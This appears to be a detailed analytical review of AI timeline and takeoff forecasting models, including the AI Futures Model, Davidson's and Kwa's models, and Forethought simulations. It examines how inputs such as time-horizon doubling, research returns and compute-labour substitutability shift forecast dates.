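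Potlogea and Ho attribute the planner's choice to the value of full automation. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would capture much of that. Ignoring discounting, spending an extra $25 trillion would pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months.

Epoch's researchers are less sure why real investment in AI is so much lower than in the model. Companies may capture only a small part of the benefits, but the R&D wedge, which represents this, hardly changes investment in 2025 because it applies to research and most of the money probably goes on chips. Uncertainty has a larger effect but still leaves investment at 15% of world output. The researchers also suggest that investors may expect regulation or heavy taxes, worry about the cost of robots for physical work, or follow each other. They accept that the model may be wrong in ways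 that investors can see. They don't settle on a main cause, but they take the model's result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

The last explanation seems at least as likely as the others. GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, and by default the planner is certain that full automation will come. Investors who doubt either assumption have good reason to spend much less.

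A 60-fold error in spending might shift the date by only one to two years. In the calculation above, three years of spending at the real 2025 level leaves the stock of chips just under one order of magnitude behind the planner's. Effective compute would make up that difference in one to two years if it grew by half to one order of magnitude a year. The delay would be longer if chips were easier to produce quickly than Epoch AI assumes, because the planner's extra trillions would then have bought more chips.

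## Which inputs move the AI Futures Model?

GATE starts from an assumed training requirement, while the AI Futures Model derives its requirement from METR's time horizons. That model's forecast date depends most on how the developers extend the trend in those horizons.

### From a time horizon to a date

The developers first project the computation available to a leading AI company and the number of people doing research there. These determine how fast software improves:

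growth rate of S = T × X / S^β

S is again software efficiency, and β, like φ in GATE, makes further improvements harder to find. X is experiment throughput, the amount of experimental work the company can do with its coders and chips. T is research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

In the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the developers explain how time horizons enter the calculation:

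1. Project effective compute as if only humans did the research, and use the projection to turn the trend in horizons over time into a trend in horizons over effective compute.
2. Extend that trend to the horizon an automated coder needs. The effective compute at that point is the training requirement.
3. Draw an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks AI can do, which has to fit an estimate of how much AI helps coders today and reach 100% at the requirement.
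4. Run the model with AI doing its share of the coding, so that software improves faster and effective compute reaches the requirement sooner.

The feedback in the last step is weak at first. Eli Lifland, the developer whose inputs give the late-2030 median, estimates that at the end of 2025 software research was only 1.1 times as fast with AI as without it. Under the model's default settings, multiplying coding labour by 100 also multiplies useful work by only about ten.

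### Three inputs that set one number

The developers, who call their sensitivity analysis basic, say the five main sliders on the model's website control the inputs that most affect the date and takeoff. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who went through the model with them, says the date of the automated coder is very sensitive to three inputs: the present doubling time of the horizon, the horizon the automated coder needs, and the difficulty growth factor. This factor sets how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. At 1, every doubling takes the same growth in effective compute, while at 0.9, each takes 10% less than the one before.

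A fourth input, the rate at which AI's research taste improves, has the most influence on the time from the automated coder to superintelligence.

| Input | Developers' values, December 2025 | Published effect |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty growth factor | Below 1 | Can move the automated coder from 2028 to 2049 |
| Present doubling time | 5.5 months | With a factor of 1, a 4-month doubling time moves the date from 2034 to 2030 |
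| Required horizon, at 80% success | 3 years (Daniel Kokotajlo) or about 125 years (Lifland) | Even the highest setting cannot delay the date to 2040 by itself |
| Improvement in research taste | 0.25 doublings per doubling of effective compute | Mainly changes the time after the automated coder |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives the range from 2028 to 2049. Kwa wrote it partly because he found this sensitivity excessive. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives the figures for a factor of 1, which use Kokotajlo's other inputs. Setting the factor to 1 delays Kokotajlo's date by five years.

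Kwa had also noticed that raising the factor from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the time from automated coder to superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than 4. That seemed odd, because the developers use horizons only for the first stage. Someone replying to him suspected that the later start was responsible, and tested this by delaying the automated coder in different ways:

| Change to the starting settings | Automated coder | Superintelligence |
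|---|---|---|
| Difficulty growth factor of 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 |
| Doubling time of 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 |
| Highest required horizon, factor of 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 |
| The same, with a doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 |

Takeoff lasts a little over four years in every row. The three inputs together set the effective compute an automated coder needs, so different combinations that imply the same requirement give nearly the same forecast. Takeoff is slower after a late start, probably because compute is growing more slowly by then.

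As in Davidson's model, then, the date depends mainly on the training requirement.

### What is a longer required horizon worth?

Suppose AI systems can do one-hour coding tasks with 80% success, and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a one-year horizon then takes log2(2,000), or 11.0 doublings, and reaching a three-year horizon takes 12.6. The difference is log2(3), or about 1.6 doublings, whatever the starting horizon. If each doubling takes four months, the longer requirement adds about six months. Kokotajlo cut his requirement from three years to one in April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

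Reaching Lifland's 125 years takes 17.9 doublings, which adds another 21 months. Modest errors in the starting horizon matter much less. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent horizons, measured at 50% success, by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, which adds about six weeks if the trend is otherwise unchanged.

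These figures assume that every doubling takes equally long. If each takes a fraction q of the time of the one before, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take

d × (1 − q^n) / (1 − q)

If effective compute grows steadily, q is the difficulty growth factor. With a first doubling of four months, the formula gives these waiting times in months:

| Required horizon | Doublings | q = 1 | q = 0.95 | q = 0.9 |
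|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 11.0 | 44 | 34 | 27 |
| 3 working years | 12.6 | 50 | 38 | 29 |
| 125 working years | 17.9 | 72 | 48 | 34 |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 80 | 40 |

When q is 0.9, requiring a three-year horizon instead of a one-year horizon adds two months, and an infinite horizon is 40 months away. The required horizon matters a lot if growth is close to exponential, but hardly at all if doublings get easier quickly.

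The effect of the difficulty growth factor, q, also depends on the requirement. Lowering q from 1 to 0.9 moves the forecast 17 months earlier when the requirement is one year and 38 months earlier when it is 125 years. Lifland's forecast should therefore be more sensitive to q than Kokotajlo's, and varying one input at a time from one developer's values cannot give the right ranking for the other.

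Switching to exponential growth delays the forecast more in the full model than in the formula. With Kokotajlo's three-year requirement and a first doubling of 5.5 months, raising q from 0.9 to 1 adds 2.4 years in the formula, while switching to exponential growth in the model adds five. His default factor may not be exactly 0.9, but slower growth in inputs probably explains much of the difference. AI Futures Project told a reader that its projected growth in computation and human labour slows over time. In Kwa's approximation of the computation forecast, computation grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and 2-fold in 2030, and the rate then falls gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Any change that delays an already late forecast pushes it into years when each further doubling takes longer, much as in Cotra's model.

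One commenter on the model disputes this slowdown. He argues that a straight line against time usually predicts better than one against investment, as it did for computer chips, so the horizon trend should continue until something drastic happens. One reply was that if a collapse in investment would end the trend, a smaller fall should slow it. Another commenter cited a comparison of 62 technologies in which cumulative production predicted costs only slightly better than time did, which gives the developers some support.

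### Does each doubling get easier?

The developers' main argument for faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons starts from their expectation that AI will eventually outperform people at coding tasks of any length. On the natural reading of a time horizon, such a system has an infinite one. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so at some point the trend must grow faster than exponentially. They also think that going from one month to four months may take fewer new skills than going from one week to four weeks.

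The argument about infinity is sound, but it barely constrains the size of the factor. With q at 0.99 and a first doubling of four months, the horizon also becomes infinite, after 33 years. At that setting, the model forecasts an automated coder in 2040, so someone can accept the argument and still get a date about ten years later than the developers' medians.

Horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, which could help to settle the size of the factor. Kokotajlo thinks this might be the start of the upward bend, but he leans towards attributing it to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its own attempts. Companies started from a small base and cannot keep up that pace once reinforcement learning takes up most of their training computation. Other benchmarks also sped up, though there is no theoretical reason to expect them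 to grow faster than exponentially.

A commenter on the model objected that the argument about infinity concerns only the relationship between an AI system's abilities and its measured horizon. It is not a reason to think that abilities will improve faster, or that coding requires less ability than we thought. If horizons rise steeply at a lower level of ability than expected, an automated coder may simply correspond to a higher horizon. Lifland answered that a very high horizon is itself direct evidence that a system can do the job.

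Both can be right, but the objection shows that the growth factor and the required horizon should not vary independently. Kokotajlo is similarly unsure whether he should have kept the required horizon fixed when he switched to exponential growth in his own test, because the switch changes what he takes a horizon to mean. In the table above, a 125-year requirement with q at 0.9 takes 34 months, and a one-year requirement with q at 1 takes 44. Changing both inputs therefore moves the date by 10 months, compared with 38 if only q changes. For this reason, the published range of 2028 to 2049 probably overstates the uncertainty about the date.

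### From the automated coder to superintelligence

After AI has taken over coding, the model focuses on research taste. The next milestone is a system with taste as good as the best human researcher's, which makes human researchers unnecessary. The last is superintelligence, which the developers define as a system that exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional.

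With Lifland's inputs, the median time from automated coder to superintelligence is about five years, and 26% of runs take less than one year. He and Kokotajlo expect a faster takeoff than the model gives, with medians of about 2 and 1.5 years respectively. Lifland's reasons include the automation of chip research and production, which the model leaves out.

The result depends on whether better research taste can keep accelerating progress without more computation or better coding. Let m be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of the research speed-up takes b times as long as the last:

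b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The developers' median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, so b is 1.2 and progress from taste alone gradually slows. If m is larger than β, b is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the last. This happens in 38% of runs, and m would have to rise by only 27% from its median to match the median β.

The developers have little evidence for m. They assume that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about three standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. They extend the same curve to AI systems beyond the human range, up to a limit. Kwa says he has no idea whether a system nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments 50 times as well. A survey of 12 people roughly supports the shape of the curve within the human range, but the developers advise treating the survey with great caution.

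Several other inputs can make takeoff last longer than 6.5 years. The most uncertain of them is the speed of research with unlimited coding labour but no extra chips, with a 90% range of 2 to 201 times the present rate.

The same inputs can also affect both stages. The value of b is below about 0.7 in 35% of runs where a superhuman coder (a slightly more demanding version of the automated coder) arrives in 2027, compared with 17% of all runs. Part of this link comes from the developers' assumption that coding ability and research taste tend to improve together. Kokotajlo doubts that early arrival goes with fast takeoff, because if the automated coder arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more computation by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast.

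### Thirty-three inputs or eight?

Kwa counts 33 inputs in the model and objects that readers have to trust whoever chose the values as well as the structure. The developers reply that a few inputs matter much more than the rest, and that users can switch off some features to get a simpler model. They do not claim that the values are objective. Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the model's timelines very much, but he trusts no other single method more.

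Kwa also objects to the required horizons. It is unclear what a three-year horizon means, because a person on a three-year project gets feedback from managers and works with colleagues. He thinks 3 and 125 years are both far more than AI needs before coding stops being the bottleneck. Kokotajlo agrees about 125 years and says this is a large part of why his own value is lower. Another commenter defends high values as an allowance for experienced staff's unwritten knowledge.

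Kwa's alternative model for METR has eight inputs and does not use time horizons. In the model, the share of AI research that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa tested each input while drawing the others at random from their distributions, which is close to what Schneider-Joseph had asked Davidson to do.

The two inputs that stood out were β, the rate at which software improvements get harder to find, and the growth in effective compute needed to raise automation from 50% to 73%, which Kwa puts between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. Changing one of these inputs alone delays the median past 2036 only if the required compute growth is close to 67-fold. With β at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median is 2034.

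Even without time horizons, the amount of effective compute needed for automation remains uncertain. On Kwa's curve, going from 50% to 99% automation takes between 3.0 and 8.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute. At his starting growth rates, 5-fold a year for software and 2.6-fold for computation, the high end would take almost five years longer than the low end, before any speed-up from AI.

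The horizon-based requirement is uncertain by a similar amount. With the same growth rates and a present doubling time of 5.5 months, the one-hour example gives an automated coder after 3.5 orders of magnitude if the required horizon is one year and q is 0.9, and after 9.2 orders of magnitude if the required horizon is 125 years and q is 1.

Kwa expects that measuring uplift (how much AI increases what coders and researchers get done) would pin down the date much better than measuring horizons. He may be right, but the ranges in his model are educated guesses, and he spent about 15 hours on the whole project. In August 2026, AI Futures Project published an update that also uses uplift and revenue to forecast coding automation.

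## How much depends on research returns and on whether AI labour can replace experiments?

In the AI Futures Model, the speed of takeoff depends on whether AI gets better at choosing experiments faster than software improvements get harder to find. Other models of automated research describe a similar balance using two inputs. The software return, r, is how much software improves as research accumulates. Substitutability is how easily AI researchers can replace the computation needed for experiments. These inputs have a very large effect on how fast AI improves once it can do AI research by itself, but a much smaller effect on when it reaches that point.

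### Why a return of one is a threshold

The derivation starts from GATE's research equation, without its limit on how good algorithms can get:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

S is software efficiency, I is research input, and r is λ/φ. While people do the research, I depends on how many of them companies hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so I = c × S for some constant c, and

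growth rate of S = θ × c^λ × S^(λ − φ)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than φ, and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too few AI researchers to offset the greater difficulty of the next one, so growth slows. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the same reasoning and adds that assuming a fixed stock of chips is conservative, because research input would grow faster if the stock grew too.

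Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(φ − λ) times as long as the one before. The next table uses Davidson's value of two thirds for λ and assumes that the first doubling after automation takes two months. The lowest and highest values of r in the table are the ends of Forethought's range, and 1.2 is Forethought's median.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to improve software 1,000-fold |
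|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 170 years |
| 0.83 | 1.10 | 32 months |
| 1 | 1 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 14 months |
| 3.6 | 0.72 | 7 months |

The forecast for a thousandfold improvement does not change abruptly as r crosses 1. Forecasts that assume r is 0.83 and 1.2 differ by about a year and a half. Very low values of r change the forecast far more than very high ones, so ruling out 0.4 is more useful than finding out whether r is above or below 1.

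### How high are software returns?

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each update improves its play and record how many tests they run on proposed changes. From these records, Epoch AI estimates r at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of publishing authors, so it started from a broad prior and updated on a single data point. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives the resulting intervals.

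| Field | 90% interval for r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming, a method for optimising plans under constraints | 0.2–3.1 |

The medians for all four fields are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes 1. Returns for the American economy as a whole are much lower. Epoch AI cites a figure of 0.32, and its own replication gives 0.25.

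*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses paper counts to estimate research returns, r, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's staff and computation since late 2022. In natural-log units, they put annual growth at 1.1 for software efficiency, 1.3 for computation and 0.85 for staff, and they give computation two thirds of the weight. Dividing the growth in software efficiency by the weighted growth in inputs gives an r of about 0.96.

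Ho and Whitfill think both measures miss a lot. Counting only language papers leaves out some of the research behind language models, such as work in computer vision that contributed to residual connections. Counting only company staff leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than company research, so including it would raise r. But dividing one growth rate by another may overstate returns, as *Estimating Idea Production* found for chess.

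The derivation also requires progress in the cost of running AI researchers, but the vision estimate concerns the cost of training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much experience a system needs. Together, the estimates suggest that software's return is unlikely to be as low as the whole economy's, but they cannot show whether r is above or below 1.

### What happens when experiments run short

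The derivation assumes that thinking is the only input to research. Economists often describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity function, which for AI research is

R = [s × E^ρ + (1 − s) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

R is research output, E is the computation available for experiments, and L is research labour, all measured as multiples of today's level. At today's levels, 1% more computation raises output by s%. If companies spend efficiently, s is also the share of the research budget that goes to computation. ρ measures how easily computation and labour can replace each other, as it did for tasks in Davidson's model and GATE.

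When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks to zero as AI labour grows without limit. If computation stays at today's level (E = 1), output can therefore never exceed s^(1/ρ). The table gives output for a share of 0.3.

| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 41 | 9.6 | 3.3 |
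| Unlimited | No limit | 410 | 11 | 3.3 |

When labour merely doubles, substitutability hardly matters. It becomes decisive when labour grows a thousandfold.

Computation's share, s, matters as much as ρ, although the published debate is mostly about ρ. If s is two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guess, the limit at ρ = −0.2 falls from 410 to less than 8.

Substitutability also changes the threshold for r. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the conditions for explosive growth on fixed hardware. If ρ is positive, r must still exceed 1. If ρ is 0, r × (1 − s) must exceed 1, so r must be above 1.4 if s is 0.3 and above 3 if s is two thirds. If ρ is negative, growth can explode only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without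 AI.

Ho and Whitfill apply the condition for ρ = 0 to their own estimates. They all fall below 1 when multiplied by a third, so even a mild bottleneck would undo most of the case for a lasting acceleration.

### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how easily computation and researchers substitute for each other from the choices AI companies make. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If a company responds by spending a larger share of its budget on computation, computation and researchers are probably substitutes, whereas a smaller share suggests they are probably complements. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and estimated how much computation per employee rises when wages rise relative to the price of computation.

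They report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. They estimate σ in two ways, one using the total computation available for research and the other using the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models. The second allows for the possibility that an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

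| Data used | σ, total computation | σ, frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 company-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different method for computation prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The answer depends on whether the input is measured as computation, which became cheaper, or as frontier experiments, which became more expensive. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on computation. That looks like substitution if the input was getting cheaper, and like a bottleneck if it was getting more expensive.

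The main estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless frontier experiments also increase.

Neither result is solid. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their robustness tests as qualitatively similar, but the total-computation estimate drops below 1 when they change how they calculate prices. The estimate for 2020 onwards is within one standard error of 1.

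The frontier estimate has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computation, so they assumed it was a third of training computation for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they admit this could make the estimate badly wrong. Once the regression controls for training computation, only headcount is left to explain, so the estimate is weak evidence about how companies use experiments.

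The ratio itself is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. On that estimate, experiments used nine times as much computation as final runs, instead of a third as much. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over time would. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, describes their own findings on substitutability as inconclusive.

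### The argument over bottlenecks

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of experiments could soon stop an acceleration driven by software alone. Its guide was an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. At that value, Epoch AI wrote, the acceleration would end before software had improved tenfold. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that, with that ρ and equal shares for labour and computation, even unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most six times as fast as today.

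Davidson has several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI research:

- Studies of manufacturing usually cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could change it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of more workers, and AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one.
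- Bottlenecks weaken over time as people reorganise production. AI researchers might do this in days or weeks.
- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so companies can run more of them on the same chips.

The last reason would return the threshold to r = 1. If doubling software efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, research output doubles whatever the value of ρ. But this holds only if small experiments remain informative. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, better algorithms don't increase the number a company can run.

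Davidson replies that algorithms have kept improving even though the world can now run far fewer frontier-scale experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown much faster than the supply of chips. This is probably the best evidence against a strict bottleneck.

However, Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite further evidence that algorithms have improved faster at large scales than at small ones, much as Schneider-Joseph argued in his review of Davidson's model. In an extreme version of this idea, the latest algorithms are no better than older ones until a company can afford a large enough training run. Automated researchers could then invent excellent algorithms but have to wait for more chips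 to benefit from them.

Davidson chooses a ρ between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a maximum speed-up below 30 hard to believe. That intuition is about the maximum, and the ρ that matches it depends on s. A maximum of about 30 implies a ρ of −0.2 if the shares are equal, and −0.12 if computation's share is two thirds.

He also expects a bottleneck this weak to make little difference until AI labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. He seems to underestimate its effect, because with equal shares, a thousandfold increase in labour raises output about 32-fold at ρ = 0 but only tenfold at ρ = −0.2. Overall, he gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without new hardware.

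A commenter on Davidson's post objects to the constant-elasticity function. The function treats labour and computation alike, so at a ρ of −0.4 extra computation without extra people could also speed up research at most sixfold. Computation for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and research labour by three or four at most. If the function were right, most of that computation would have been wasted unless computation had been extremely scarce at the start. The objection seems strong for long extrapolations, but it does not show that progress would continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

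Even with plenty of chips, research may be hard to divide among many workers. The usual research equation doesn't limit how much work can be done in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could double software efficiency in ten minutes. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on how much research effort can be used at once. Some experiments need the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating each other's work.

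In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast the limit rises as technology improves. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual threshold applies. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but later. If it rises only fast enough to sustain steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. So r above 1 may not be enough for explosive growth. We can learn little about this limit from historical data because researchers have usually been too scarce to reach it.

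### How fast could a software-driven acceleration be?

Forethought simulated what happens after AI automates AI research, with computation held constant. The simulations draw values for the initial speed-up from automation, for r, for the diminishing returns to parallel work, and for how far software can improve.

| Progress at the recent overall pace | Probability of compression into a year or less | Into four months or less |
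|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

These figures compare progress from software alone with recent progress from software and hardware together. Fitting three years of that combined progress into one year therefore requires six years' worth of software progress, and fitting ten years into one requires about twenty.

These results depend on how severe the bottleneck is. Under the manufacturing value of ρ that Epoch AI used, software progress could reach at most about six times today's speed. Even the three-year result would then need research to run at its maximum speed all year, and the ten-year result would be impossible. At ρ = −0.2 with equal shares, the maximum is 32 times today's speed, which allows both results if improvements do not get harder to find too quickly.

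The estimate of software's limits is another weak point. In the discussion of the Forethought study, its author agreed with a critic that the range for these limits should have been much wider, which would put more probability on very dramatic outcomes.

### Is the feedback already self-sustaining?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would already keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computation stopped growing. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

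return to research × gain in research effort per unit of AI capability × gain in capability per unit of software efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They put the return to research at 1 because research inputs and software efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. A 2.7-fold improvement in efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so the condition holds if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

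Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as productively with AI. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released alongside its first coding agent in February 2025. If the whole fourfold gain came over those 16 points, each point added about 9%. The product of the three quantities is then just under 0.6, so the feedback is not yet self-sustaining. They think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would make the true figure lower.

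However, this result is sensitive to two choices. The first is to use the average gain of 9% per point. The gains were probably small at first, and if all of them came in the last nine points, each of those points added enough to meet the condition. The second is the estimate of the return to research, which is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which software efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that figure raises the return to 2.1 and lowers the required gain to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%.

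Other evidence suggests that returns are lower. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research input is therefore probably growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, so the same rate of software progress implies a lower return. AI agents may also have found mostly easy improvements so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agents to robots that help pick apples but reach only the low branches. "Not yet" is still the most reasonable reading, given the inflated survey figure, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty in the inputs.

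### Speed after automation and the date of automation

Whitfill and Wu's model and Forethought's simulations both start when AI can already replace AI researchers, so their results are about how fast progress would be afterwards, not when automation would happen.

To compare the two effects, suppose automating AI research takes six more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which has been growing by one order of magnitude a year, half of it from software. Suppose also that research output follows the earlier table, with computation's share at 0.3, and that improvements do not get harder to find.

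| Stage | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to automation, if AI doubles research labour on average | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |
| Time to automation, if AI multiplies it by ten on average | 2.0 years | 3.2 years |
| Next three orders from software alone, with 1,000 times the labour | 17 days | 1.8 years |

The change in ρ moves the date of automation by two months if AI doubles labour, and by a little over a year if AI multiplies it tenfold. The same change makes the stage after automation nearly 40 times as long. The row for doubled labour is probably closer to reality for most of the way to automation, since Lifland estimates that AI had barely sped up software research by the end of 2025.

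Returns to research should also matter less for the date. While people do most of the research, a forecaster can estimate the rate of software progress from recent trends, without knowing how much of it came from high returns and how much from rapid hiring. In Kwa's model, for example, a nearly worst-case value for how quickly improvements get harder to find delays automation by only two years.

Before automation, it matters more how quickly AI takes over tasks that previously only people could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) describes a model with separate inputs for that speed and for how much research each unit of computation can support. The model leaves out experiment bottlenecks.

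How far r and ρ can move a forecast depends on the milestone. They have no effect on the dates from Cotra's model or the Direct Approach, because those models do not include AI research. They have some effect on Davidson's date for full automation, because AI does a large part of the research in the years just before that date. A forecast for superintelligence also covers the period after full automation, when a plausible change in either input can add or remove years.

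## Do the same inputs drive the median and the early dates?

Fewer inputs affect the date by which a model gives transformative AI a 10% chance than affect the median date, mostly because spending will probably still be growing quickly at the earlier date. Which inputs matter may also depend on the milestone being forecast.

### A ceiling that only later dates reach

Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until spending reaches its ceiling in 2030, and by 0.4 orders a year after that. A system that needs three orders of magnitude more effective compute than the largest training run at the start of 2026 arrives in 2029, with or without the ceiling. A system that needs eight orders more would arrive in 2034 if fast growth continued. With the ceiling, the first four orders take until 2030 and the other four take ten more years, so it arrives in 2040.

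The next table changes one assumption at a time and adds a system 13 orders away.

| Assumption | 3 orders away | 8 orders away | 13 orders away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in 2030 | 2029 | 2040 | 2052.5 |
| No ceiling | 2029 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Ceiling in 2032 | 2029 | 2037 | 2049.5 |
| Growth of 0.3 orders a year after the ceiling | 2029 | 2043.3 | 2060 |
| Growth of 0.8 orders a year before the ceiling | 2029.8 | 2042 | 2054.5 |
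| Requirement ten times higher | 2030 | 2042.5 | 2055 |

Only the current growth rate and the compute requirement affect the earliest date, and neither changes it by more than a year. For the system 13 orders of magnitude away, growth after the ceiling is reached matters most.

The requirement affects every column, but the early dates depend mainly on the low end of its range, while the median depends on both ends. Suppose a forecaster thinks the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 15 orders of magnitude away. With the ceiling in 2030, the 10% date is 2028.4 and the median is 2040. Ruling out the top three orders brings the median forward by almost four years but the 10% date by only about four months. Ruling out the bottom three delays the median by almost four years and the 10% date by more than four years. The most useful evidence for the early dates is therefore about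 what the next few training runs will fail to do.

### Percentiles from Davidson's simulations

Davidson ran his simulation with two distributions for the training requirement, a standard one with a median of about 10^36 FLOP and an aggressive one with a median of about 10^31 FLOP. Epoch AI confirms that this was the only difference between the two versions. The dates are for AI that can readily automate all cognitive tasks.

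| Percentile | Standard | Aggressive | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029.6 | 2027.0 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 2028.6 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2033.7 | 9.6 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 2044.1 | 26.2 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054.9 | At least 45 |

Some of this pattern is unavoidable because an early date can't move many years earlier. But the proportional change is also larger at later percentiles. Counting from the start of 2023, the year of the report, the aggressive distribution shortens the wait by 39% at the 10th percentile, 47% at the median and 55% at the 80th.

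One likely reason is that low requirements had less room to fall, because developers had already completed a training run of about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Another is that later orders of magnitude take longer to cover. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which leaves out any help from AI, effective compute first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or one every 1.4 years. Growth then slows to about 0.4 a year, or one every 2.5 years.

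Hobbhahn's best-guess rerun of Cotra's model follows the same pattern, although he changed several inputs at once. The 10% date moved from about 2032 to about 2025, the median from 2052 to 2036, and the 75% date from about 2085 to 2052.

The requirement looks more important for the early tail when one compares probabilities at a fixed date. Interpolating between Davidson's percentiles gives a chance of full automation before 2030 of about 11% with the standard distribution and 28% with the aggressive one. The probability more than doubles, which matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for arrival this decade, even though the shift in dates is only 2.6 years.

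The tails also depend on how the simulation combines its inputs. Linking low requirements to fast growth in investment makes early dates earlier and late dates later, and Davidson thinks he probably made such links too strong. But his sampling method narrows the range of dates, because it generally keeps each input between its conservative and aggressive values, even if those values are wrong.

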